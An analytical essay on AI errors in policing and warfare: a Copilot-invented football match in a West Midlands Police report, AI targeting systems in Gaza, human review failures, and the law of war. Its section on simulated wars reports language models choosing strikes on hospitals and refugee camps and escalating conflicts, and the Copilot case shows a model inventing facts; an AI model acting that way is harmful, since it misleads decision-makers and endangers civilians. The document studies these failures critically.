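The best-documented case of something a language model made up appearing in an official intelligence assessment involved a British police force, and it caused no deaths or injuries. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group, a local committee that advises on large public events, recommended that Maccabi's supporters get no tickets. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who expected disorder and cited violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

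The force then gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. The same sentence included the competition and stage, but there had been no such match.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined about 200 documents and commissioned 20 interviews. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) compares eight statements in the police report with what the Dutch police and official Dutch reports had recorded. Five of the statements are listed here.

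| Statement in the police report | What the inspection found | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Invention |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | Two events merged |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had combined several sources and stated the result as fact | Sources merged, doubt dropped |
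| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group | Roles reversed |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Exaggeration |

An interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Nobody has traced the other statements to software. Language models and people both merge separate events and leave out doubts, so someone who knew only the text of the report might well have blamed a model for all five statements. People are particularly prone to these errors when they expect to find something, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment.

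Nobody had recorded the force's online meeting with Dutch commanders, and the officer who took notes by hand threw them away after turning them into an email. The inspectors therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. They could still question the Dutch commanders, which an investigator of an air strike can't do with most sources of secret intelligence.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. He blamed the mistake on one person's Google search, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He later accepted that Copilot had produced the match. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he did so in a letter to MPs. Guildford may not have known what a subordinate had used.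 A general asked about a target file could be in the same position, so a denial is weak evidence unless someone has checked the logs or asked the people who wrote the document.

The mistake stayed in the report because some of the material never went through the force's intelligence section, whose job was to check it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. A search of Maccabi's past fixtures would have exposed the mistake in minutes.

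The invented match's effect on the decision is often exaggerated. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the inaccuracies "led to" the ban. There is no good evidence that the invented match helped to impose the ban, and the police had plenty of other reasons, some of them also false. The advisory group recommended the ban on 16 October, after spoken briefings that did not mention the match, and the written report came on 24 October. Cooke thought that the inaccuracies would have been in the minds of the commanders who recommended the ban, but he didn't establish when anyone ran the Copilot search. The invented match could have helped to keep the ban in place, because the group's chair wanted the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

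The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot. The home secretary told the House of Commons that the chief constable's denial was one of the force's misleading communications (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An inspectorate, a parliamentary committee and journalists all had to press for answers before anyone outside the force learned where one sentence had come from, even though the document was not secret by military standards and had already leaked to the press.

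### No death yet traced to an invented fact

Nobody has publicly traced any of the deaths in al-Qaim, Barisha or Minab to something a language model made up. After Minab, many people blamed Claude "without evidence", in the words of Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. Later reporting has pointed to an old database entry, which would explain the error without a model having made anything up.

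The Associated Press investigation includes a fatal strike in which AI may have played a part. In November 2023 Hoda Hijazi was fleeing the fighting on Lebanon's border with Israel by car with her mother and three daughters. Before they left, the adults had told the girls to play in front of the house so that drones would see there were children. A shop's security camera filmed the family loading jugs of water, and an air strike hit the car about a mile further on. Hijazi survived, but the strike killed her mother and her daughters, Rimas (14), Taline (12) and Liane (10).

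The next day the Israeli military released video of the strike and said it had hit just over 450 Hamas targets. The Associated Press matched the road in the video to the place where the family died. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years. He thought that AI had probably marked a house in this case, that other intelligence had placed a person there, and that the car had then driven away from it. He said the wrong house could have been on the list from the start, or the crew could have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake.

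A military spokesperson denied that AI had been used during the strike itself but would not say whether it had helped to select the target, so AI's role is inferred from circumstantial evidence. The officer described the usual procedure and guessed about this case, and he didn't mention a language model or a translation. The Associated Press's sources said it was extremely hard to identify when AI enabled an error, because analysts combine AI with so many other kinds of intelligence.

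Summaries tend to lose these distinctions. The OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), another AI-generated entry, treats faulty translation as a cause of civilian deaths. The Associated Press investigation doesn't establish that. It describes translation and data errors that an officer caught, and separately a mistaken strike of unknown cause. The entry may draw on other articles, but if it combined these two findings, its conclusion is unsupported.

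A hallucination may have contributed to a death without anyone finding out. Militaries that don't record whether AI helped choose a target are unlikely to have kept the prompt.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have studied how models behave by having them command imaginary countries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulated crises each, ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In each simulation, six copies of the same model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30 that included messages, cyber operations and air strikes.

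Fifteen of the 30 options were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 per cent. Civilian strikes per simulation averaged 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant on that measure, and the region made no clear difference.

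Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths expected from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target by averaging the deaths in three similar historical attacks. The average number of expected deaths rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because three attacks are too few for a reliable estimate, the rise is more informative than the totals. It suggests that a short test could miss harmful choices that appear only as a crisis goes on.

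In each simulation, six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Choosing at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than four, so all three models clearly avoided civilian targets, though not reliably. In a weapon, occasional failures can be intolerable even when the average is good. Repeated runs are also necessary, because a single simulation with Gemini-2.5 would have had a five-in-six chance of showing no civilian strike.

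These percentages do not measure how often military software goes wrong. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence. There was no human comparison group, and no officer could reject a model's choice. The models were general-purpose versions, not adapted for military use, and are now well behind the best available.

More importantly for an investigator, Drinkall's simulations measure whether a model picks a target such as "civilian hospital" from a menu when it has correct information about that target. In the warehouse example, the model supplies false information, and a person who wants to obey the law acts on it. A model that never picked a civilian target in the simulations could still treat two men with the same name as one person.

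Elbaum and Panter think such experiments have caused too much alarm. They adapted a war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each setting. It escalated less at low temperature or when the prompt asked it to think about risk, and it stopped choosing nuclear attacks with the de-escalation prompt. From this they argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

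Their results show that the behaviour in these games depends heavily on the setup, which weakens any general claim that language models are warlike. The results are less reassuring about real operations, because if an instruction to be calm makes a model less aggressive, an instruction to find more targets might make it more aggressive. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims or whether the model got its facts right. A model's answers vary less at a lower temperature, but it can still repeat the same false answer every time.

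General hallucination rates have some of the same limits. Models tend to make up more when answering from memory than when summarising documents they are given, and neither task is much like translating a noisy phone call in Gazan dialect. To get a relevant figure, a military would have to test its own system on the kind of material it handles and compare the results with answers that qualified people had already checked.

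### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An officer could have noticed the error in the mistranslation case, but nobody would be able to do so once an autonomous weapon had been activated. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to power weapons that operate without human intervention or to spy on American citizens. It otherwise let the military use the model as it saw fit, under a $200 million contract.

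The Pentagon assured Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it didn't want to use Claude in either way, according to Channel 4 News. But Amodei and Hegseth couldn't agree on wording that would stop the Pentagon from changing its mind later. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. Anthropic sued in March 2026.

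The Pentagon gave an assurance about its intentions but did not address whether such a weapon would be reliable. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that AI weapons are unpredictable and error-prone and cannot tell a combatant from a child. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, objected to the whole negotiation, arguing that international humanitarian law should set the limits, not a company's chief executive or a government department.

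Neither of Anthropic's conditions covered the use most relevant here, in which an officer asks Claude to summarise intelligence on a building and approves a strike based on the answer. Whether Claude is reliable enough for that depends partly on how well the officer checks the answer, and a contract that only requires a person to be involved doesn't determine how much that person will check.

The dispute also makes it harder to investigate Claude's part in the Iran war. Klare reports that Claude became part of Maven in late 2024 and that the government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military. The Pentagon demanded six months to replace the model. If it kept to that timetable, it removed Claude from its systems around September 2026. To re-run a question that an officer put to Claude in February, investigators would need the version from that month, its settings and the same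 classified documents. Anthropic may still have the model, but the Pentagon has the documents, so the two would probably have to cooperate on the test even though Anthropic took the Pentagon to court.

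## Judging whether human review was a real check

A rule that a person must review the software's targets before an attack protects civilians only if that person can recognise a bad target and stop the attack. Military officials usually describe the rule but say little about the reviewer. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. If that work includes checking targets, the added speed undermines his promise of human control.

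Khlaaf told the same programme that the separation between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because people under pressure approve whatever the software recommends. This goes too far as a general claim, since an Israeli officer did catch the mistranslated grenade part, but it may well be true of particular units at particular times.

### Questions about the person who approved

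Human Rights Watch argues that people can exercise judgement over an attack only if they have the necessary training, information, time and procedures. To assess a single strike, an investigator needs to know how long the reviewer had, what the screen showed, whether any of that information came from a source the software had not used, whether the reviewer could refuse, and how often reviewers refused.

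The log should show how much time passed between the recommendation and the approval. The reviewer can't have spent longer than that on the target, and spent less if several targets were open at once. The reason for the hurry also matters, because a rocket crew may drive away within minutes, while a house will still be there the next day. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that shortens its own schedule can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

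A reviewer who sees only a name and a score of 87 has almost no basis for disagreeing. It would help to see the reasons for the score and the age of each piece of information. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that when a platform combines many models in one smooth interface, users find it hard to question where the data came from. They think people using such systems end up approving results instead of examining the intelligence.

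Formal authority to refuse may have little effect in practice. If refusing requires a written justification and a call to a superior, while approving takes one click, tired officers will approve. Investigators should ask what happened to the last few people who refused.

The number of refusals is only useful when compared with the system's error rate, because reviewers should reject few targets if the system is very accurate. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 proposed targets, and a later audit finds that 100 of the 1,000 were wrong. Even if every rejection was correct, reviewers approved 80 wrong targets. An army could also test its reviewers by putting known false targets in the queue, provided that someone removes them before any weapon is fired. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

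### Checking data against itself

Suppose a militia member gives his phone to his brother. The database still links the number to the militia member, so the software tracks the phone to the brother's flat and proposes an attack. The reviewer's file contains a name, a number and a location, just as it would if the militia member still had the phone. A reviewer with no other information can't tell the two cases apart, however long they study the file.

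Passing a check multiplies the odds that a target is correct by the rate at which the check passes correct targets divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If nine out of ten flagged people are correct targets, the odds start at 9 to 1. If a check against a fresh source passes 95 per cent of correct targets and 20 per cent of wrong ones, passing it raises the odds to about 43 to 1. A check against the same false record passes both at the same rate, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, even if three more officers repeat it.

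Reviewers can catch a faulty inference by rereading the same data. If software flags a man because he often phones fighters, an analyst who reads his messages may discover that he is a paramedic. But correcting a false record requires information from outside the file, such as live video of the house or, at Minab, a public business directory.

### How the Gaza systems worked

The most detailed public account of people reviewing AI-generated targets in a war is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had first-hand involvement with such systems. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their account.

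In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their private homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of each commander's rank, find the address and establish when the commander was at home. That was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target. It hadn't routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who most of them were.

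Lavender supplied the names. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes its method in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a large population about whom they have confirmed nothing, so they don't need any confirmed civilians as examples. The algorithm finds what the known militants have in common, then scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by resemblance to that group. A high score therefore means that someone looks like a militant in the data, for example because they belong to the same WhatsApp group as one.

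The choice of training examples affects the score each person receives. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A system trained on civil defence workers' phone habits will tend to flag other people with civilian jobs.

People above a chosen threshold became potential targets. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, while superiors shouted for more. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said the numbers "changed all the time", and the investigation doesn't establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, though the figure is often cited as the size of a kill list.

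The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. The magazine described it in November 2023, in an investigation based on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and republished by Progressive Hub. According to The Conversation, that report said the system generates targets "almost automatically", and a former officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Rehak says that it classifies buildings by use, from private homes to military sites, but that much less is known about it than about Lavender. The reported 20-second reviews and 10 per cent error rate concern Lavender, not the Gospel.

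The Where's Daddy? system tracked thousands of marked people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home, which the officer then marked for bombing. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that the decision seemed serious in retrospect.

Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that by 10 November 2023 the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, though the figure doesn't separate targets proposed by AI from the rest.

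### The 20-second review

About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists. +972 Magazine's sources said that from then on, they had to treat its classification of someone as a militant almost as an order, and didn't have to find out why the system had flagged the person or look at the raw intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

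Officers checked only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to the target's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But according to B., most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the check misses these errors because the person using the phone is male. Suppose 100 marked people include ten mistakes, two of them women. Even if officers identify every woman, they remove only two people, leaving eight mistakes among 98, and the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8.

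As B. describes it, this review fails nearly every test. It took seconds, it ignored the underlying evidence, and superiors pressed for approval. The voice the reviewer listened to came from the same phone that the system might have attributed to the wrong person. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David described similar pressure in his surveillance unit, which became a targeting unit when the war began, because its commander wanted some success to show his superiors. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations. David doesn't say whether AI helped to compile his unit's lists. How often Lavender's reviewers refused a male target is unknown.

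The "20 seconds" is one officer's estimate of his own routine for alleged junior militants. Another officer defended the practice by saying that verification was worth the time only for senior commanders. The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two to save bombs. But the blanket approval came about two weeks into the war, and another source said tens of thousands of people were added to the tracking systems a few weeks later. The officers may have served in different units, or someone's memory may be wrong. Dated records of the approvals would show how long the practice lasted.

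### The sample behind the 10 per cent

The army approved the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Sampling error isn't the main problem with that figure, since even a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points, or a range of roughly 87 to 93 per cent.

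The changing threshold is a more serious problem. A sample measures accuracy at the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes. B. said that at times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to those periods unless someone repeated the check.

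It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. The magazine says in one place that the sample tested affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not in its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so the two standards could classify a police officer differently. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have counted someone carrying a borrowed phone as a correct identification. Each of these problems would tend to push the true error rate above 10 per cent, though nobody outside the army can say how far.

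The army knew the error rate, but this did not lead it to look for the individual errors. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. An error rate of 10 per cent across a list can help in deciding whether to use the list, but an officer can't use it to determine whether the man in a particular house was listed by mistake.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It also denied having a policy of killing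 tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. A few days after the investigation came out, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using the software to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024).

The army's denial that AI predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a New Yorker article in the AI Incident Database. That year the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200 also described, in a lecture at Tel Aviv University, a system that rates people by their likeness to known militants. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides. He said the system had found Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold,"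 he said. He was speaking before the controversy and had no reason to exaggerate how predictive the tool was.

The military's claim about human review is harder to refute, because a directive requiring independent examination may well exist. The military's reply describes what analysts "must" do, while the officers describe what they did, so the two accounts can both be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the press reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

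The grade "reported by people with direct knowledge" therefore applies to Lavender's role in the campaign as a whole, but not to its role in any single strike. The lecture confirms that the army had a tool of this kind.

### Testimony from 2026

In September 2026 Abraham returned to the subject with the film-maker Rachel Szor in the documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers for it over three years, most of them intelligence officers. The film is therefore broader than the 2024 investigation but not independent of it. The directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, and all the soldiers are again anonymous.

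The officers described a system that drew on data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up from a child's phone, were enough to trigger an air strike (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). The military did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the film. Israel says it goes to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, which Hamas denies.

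One officer's account shows a different failure from B.'s. In hundreds of cases, he knew at the time that a family was living normally in the house, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying, and he still cleared the attack. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." He already had recent, detailed information from inside the building, and another ten minutes of review would not have saved anyone. An investigator who measured only the length of the review might have rated it highly.

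Ben Daniel, writing in +972 Magazine in November 2026, argues that approving each strike separately made mass bombing look like thousands of lawful decisions. This is a fair criticism of any inquiry that looks at one file at a time, since an officer can follow the rules in every case while the total becomes enormous. Ben Daniel also claims that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, which is harder to accept. By his own account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned about 48 hours into the war that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and answered, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings." A government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily with a much worse target list.

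### Mistaken targets and permitted deaths

Many of the civilians killed in these strikes, including families, probably died in strikes that went as planned rather than because of a wrong identification, given how many civilian deaths the army allowed. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by Lavender. In earlier assassinations of low-ranking militants it had allowed none. For senior commanders it sometimes allowed more than 100, and a source said it authorised about 300 in the October 2023 strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

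The same investigation includes an American comparison. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against ISIS, said that the permitted number of civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. To carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, he needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

An inquiry into a bombed house has to distinguish at least four situations.

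| What happened | Why civilians died | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The marked man was a militant and was at home | The army had accepted their deaths in advance | The limit in force that day and the estimate for the house |
| The marked man was a civilian | Wrong identification of him, plus the accepted deaths of others in the house | Phone records, his employer, accounts from people who knew him |
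| The marked man was a militant but was elsewhere | The location was wrong or out of date | The time of the last signal from his phone and the time of impact |
| More people were in the house than the army expected | The estimate was wrong | The estimate and a list of the dead |

The last two are reported problems. The officers told +972 Magazine that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household and that, because nobody had checked in real time, bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left. Abraham and Szor say that in many cases the target was not there at all.

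The distinction matters because strikes on correctly identified militants can still cause most of the civilian deaths. Suppose an army bombs 100 houses, each containing one man marked by Lavender and five of his relatives, and everyone inside dies. If ten of the marked men are civilians, the strikes on the 90 militants kill 450 relatives, and the other ten strikes kill the ten misidentified men and 50 relatives. About 88 per cent of the 510 civilian deaths therefore occur in strikes with a correct identification. Eliminating Lavender's identification errors would have prevented the other 60 deaths.

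A higher limit on accepted bystander deaths also makes each identification error worse. An army that accepts 15 other deaths when it attacks a junior militant can kill 16 civilians if it misidentifies him, instead of the one it would kill if it attacked only when he was alone.

The software may have contributed to deaths in strikes on correctly identified militants, even though those deaths aren't AI errors. According to B., the army didn't know who the junior militants were until it used Lavender to identify them, and officers needed automatic tracking to find thousands of them at home. Without these tools, many of the families would probably not have died in this way. The officers and commanders who set the limits are more directly responsible for the number of deaths.

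### Experiments on deference to machines

The Gaza officers had reasons to approve other than deference to a machine, including anger, orders and a shortage of time. Experiments can show whether people defer to machines without those pressures. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

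People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's responses also depended on how hard the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. A short army training course might therefore turn a sceptic into someone who trusts the system too readily.

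In simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its label and had to decide whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, doing so about two-thirds of the time in one of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

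Random advice is an extreme test. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the person will do better on average by always agreeing with the system. This is roughly how the officers justified relying on Lavender. But a reviewer who always agrees catches none of the system's errors, so the army can't count that person as a safeguard.

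Both experiments predate the models armies use now, but they tested human behaviour, which changes more slowly. More recent evidence from medicine suggests professional skill offers only partial protection against bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six case descriptions with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The study had no group without AI, so some of that gap may come from good advice helping the second group. None of these studies tested officers reviewing real targets, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for a strike cell, though they do make B.'s description of himself as a stamp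 easier to believe.

### Whether people alone would do better

People make terrible mistakes without AI. The drone crew in Kabul had about eight hours and still killed ten civilians. The World Central Kitchen cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, visible from the air (AP, 2026), but the people inside were killed anyway. B. argued from his own experience, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said of the killing, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

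Supporters of military AI argue that it could reduce human error and civilian harm. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds that these claims are in tension with reports from Gaza. Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing AI systems with people, because the two produce the outcome together. An army considering Lavender is choosing between an analyst who has a day to assess a target and an analyst who has Lavender and 20 seconds.

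The number of targets matters as much as accuracy. If an analyst identifies 20 targets in a month and gets 15 per cent wrong, three are mistakes. Software that supplies 1,000 targets and gets 10 per cent wrong produces 100 mistakes. The software is more accurate but does far more harm, unless the army would otherwise have bombed 1,000 places chosen with even less care. B.'s argument is strongest in that case, which was plausible in October 2023.

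Still, the failures in the Kabul and World Central Kitchen strikes are a poor argument for quicker review. In both cases, people approved an attack without checking their interpretation against information that could have corrected it. Software that proposes more targets doesn't supply that information, though software that searched for contrary evidence might.

One restriction described in the Gaza testimony did stop attacks. B. said that after the first week the army cut the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because his unit couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The lower limit had this effect even though the officers, their software and their anger were the same, but the army then raised it again.

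## Deciding who is responsible in law

Whether a strike broke the law is a separate question from who is responsible for it. An officer who approves a false target in 20 seconds has reviewed it badly but may not have committed a crime. A state can owe compensation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone of it, and the company whose software recommended the target may owe nothing. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addresses only whether the strike was lawful and leaves American accountability to *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

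### What an attacker has to check

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A former barracks that now houses a school fails this test, even if a database still lists it as military. If it is unclear whether a building normally used by civilians is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

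Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and timing that keep harm to civilians low, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats these rules as customary law that binds every state.

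"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A patrol under fire may have only seconds to check a target through binoculars. Planners choosing fixed buildings to strike on the first day of a war that their own side will start can check more, because they have satellite images, the internet and some control over when the war begins.

Suppose a crew watches a farmhouse for two days, sees only gunmen and attacks, unaware that a family is hiding in the cellar. The mistake was reasonable if nothing available to the crew pointed to the family. If the crew's headquarters had an unopened message from a neighbour about the family, someone failed to check. The crew might still have acted reasonably, because each person's duty to check depends on what that person could find out.

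AI can make more checks feasible. An army whose software can compare a thousand buildings with a public map overnight can't easily argue that it had no time to do so. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that targeting platforms let planners choose datasets and can flag old data. In the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she argues that if Maven worked from outdated records at Minab, the failure to set it up properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. On this view, the breach may have occurred months before the strike, when someone chose the settings.

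### The state and the honest mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including with software. A claimant needs to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke a rule, but doesn't have to establish whether an error began in a database, a model or an officer's judgment.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the rule of distinction. One view is that the target must actually be a military objective, so a state that aims at a school has breached the law even if everyone involved believed it was a barracks. Just Security starts from this position but notes that the United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably believed the target was a military objective. When Britain ratified the protocol, it similarly declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them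 at the time.

Legal responsibility depends largely on whether an attack is "directed at" the object that is really there or the one the attacker believes is there. The good-faith view, which goes by the attacker's belief, gives people a rule they can obey, since even the most careful officer can't act on facts that nobody could have discovered. However, it leaves victims of a careful mistake with no breach to complain of. The stricter view, which goes by what is really there, gives them one, but it also makes a blameless officer's decision a violation by the state.

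The dispute matters less than it seems for most AI errors. The American qualifier protects only reasonable beliefs, and failing to verify is a separate breach, so the two views give different answers only when the attacker checked properly and was still wrong.

In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions when its aircraft dropped cluster bombs near the Ayder school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in June 1998. The commission accepted that the pilots might not have aimed at the school, and thought it possible that the computers of two aircraft had held the same inaccurate targeting data. It did not need to know who had loaded the data to find Eritrea liable.

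An AI recommendation should therefore make little difference to a state's liability, except as evidence. At Minab, one part of the American government had reportedly known since 2019 that the building was a school. The officers who approved the strike may not have known, but they and the analyst who logged the change worked for the same state, which had left their databases unconnected.

Crootof, a law professor, worries about mistakes that break no law. A state is responsible only if it commits an internationally wrongful act, and a person is criminally liable only if they acted wilfully. She considers both standards appropriate but thinks that together they leave a loophole for accidents. She would close it with a compensation scheme that doesn't require proof of a violation.

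### What makes a commander a criminal

A commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering a strike. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Under Article 30, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent. An officer who carelessly but sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks has therefore not intentionally attacked a school, though the same carelessness would be enough to put the state in breach.

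Other courts have accepted less than full intent. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. A commander who sees a substantial risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway without good reason is reckless, while one who should have seen the risk but didn't is negligent. Human Rights Watch's March 2026 statement on Minab, *Iran*, also counts reckless violations as war crimes. Just Security, relying on the Rome Statute, doubts that even gross negligence is enough.

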